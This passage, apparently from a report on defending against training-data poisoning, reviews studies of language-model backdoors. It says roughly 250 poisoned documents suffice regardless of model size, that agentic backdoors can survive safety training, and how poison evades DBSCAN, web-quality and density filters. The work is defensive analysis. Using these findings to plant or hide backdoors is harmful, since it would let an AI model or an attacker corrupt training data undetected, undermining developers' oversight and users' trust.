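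These losses can fall on particular groups of people. *FairOD* (2020) notes that outlier detectors are meant to find statistical minorities, so they tend to flag members of social minorities too, especially when the groups differ greatly in size. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) found a similar bias in a filter designed to protect privacy. On a set of coloured digits, the filter removed minority examples more often than majority ones and reduced accuracy on the minority more. The bias weakened as the minority's share of the data grew.

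A defender should therefore report worst-group accuracy as well as the average. Another useful measure comes from *Picket* (2020), which describes a filter for corrupted tables of data. For each group, it is

number of clean examples kept / number of clean examples before filtering.

In the first example, this is 90% for the class as a whole, 100% for the common type and 0% for the rare type. The defender can estimate it by running the filter on trusted data, if that data includes enough rare examples. The test set must also include enough rare examples, because with 100 test cases from a group and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about five percentage points.

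Some detectors are designed to correct the bias. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) modifies a density-based detector to treat groups more equally, with only a small loss in detection quality. But someone has to define the groups first, and most of the rare types in a large collection of text or images may not have names.

### A few hundred documents among millions

In very large training sets, poison can make up a tiny fraction of the data and still work. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more data for larger models, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, meant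 to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. In smaller experiments with other backdoors, including some added during fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data.

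The study covers a narrow set of backdoors and didn't test whether those planted during initial training would survive realistic safety training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that a different kind of backdoor could survive such training in models with up to 4 billion parameters, though it weakened sharply when poison made up a smaller share of the data.

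This complicates the earlier argument that a fixed number of poisoned points becomes easier to isolate as the dataset grows. More clean data lets DBSCAN use a smaller radius if it fills in the same region more densely. But a larger collection of text also covers more subjects, authors and formats, many of which form small groups, and the extra data does little to weaken the attack.

Suppose the largest dataset had 260 million documents, and 1% of them belonged to about 10,400 legitimate groups of about 250 documents each. If the poison formed one more group of that size, a filter that removed every such group would discard 2.6 million clean documents to catch 250 poisoned ones. The dataset could spare 1% of its documents, but the model might lose most of what it could learn about thousands of small subjects.

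Reviewing the groups would be more practical than deleting them. At one minute per group, a person could check a sample from each in about 170 hours and would probably notice gibberish. But Hu and colleagues showed that ordinary-looking prose can also plant a backdoor, and they argue that such prose leaves little for an anomaly filter to detect.

The filter must also find most of the poison. Suppose 100 poisoned documents are too few to plant a backdoor. The filter then needs to find 60% of the poison if the attacker inserts 250 documents, and 96% if the attacker inserts 2,500.

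Tests on document collections for retrieval systems suggest that clean text may not be dense enough for DBSCAN. *CleanBase* (2026) found that malicious documents aimed at the same question formed tight clusters, while harmless documents were widely scattered. Jung and colleagues tested DBSCAN on poison that was deliberately spread out. It labelled about 95% or more of the retrieved documents as noise at every radius, so a filter that discarded noise would have removed almost all of them.

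The usual methods for cleaning web text don't solve the problem either. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated adding poisoned comments to web pages, then applied standard filters for format, language and quality. About 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments passed, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments. The filters removed most pages of both kinds, so they did little to single out the poison. Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

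### Density filters at larger scale

No published study appears to have tested DBSCAN, or any other density-based poison filter, on the pretraining text of a large language model. The closest test is by Huang and colleagues, who found that backdoored images had sparse neighbourhoods in CLIP models and used this sparsity to filter about 2.3 million image-caption pairs.

Their filter compares the density around each image with the density around its neighbours, so it is less likely than DBSCAN to discard sparse but evenly spaced data. In the earlier example, the rarer clean points were at each whole number from 11 to 20, and DBSCAN discarded them when the radius was below 1. Compared with its neighbours, the point at 15 would not be unusual, because the points around it are just as far apart.

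After training a model to represent the images, the researchers scored the whole dataset in 15 minutes on four graphics processors. They then removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and trained a new model. This reduced the success rates of most attacks to below 1%, although two remained at about 10% and 15%. When 0.01% of the data was poisoned, the filter removed roughly 1,000 pairs for every poisoned pair in the dataset.

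Huang and colleagues report that filtering did not significantly reduce accuracy on clean images. Some of the removed pairs were useless anyway, such as placeholders reading "this image is no longer available". But after an attack with several triggers, simple classifiers trained on the new model's representations averaged 54.2% accuracy across seven datasets, compared with 57.3% without filtering. The drop was larger on photographs of food, from 54.4% to 47.1%. This could be chance, since accuracy changed much less after most of the other attacks. Huang and colleagues also don't report how many rare but valid images the filter removed.

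Other image collections are far larger. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes one with 5.85 billion image-caption pairs and another that started with 12.8 billion. For a third, developers used k-means to efficiently search 1.2 billion images for ones similar to a trusted set. Clustering is therefore possible at that scale, but these developers used it to select useful images, not to find poison. Gupta and Passerone's poison detector uses classifiers trained on known attacks, and they tested it on 176,200 images.
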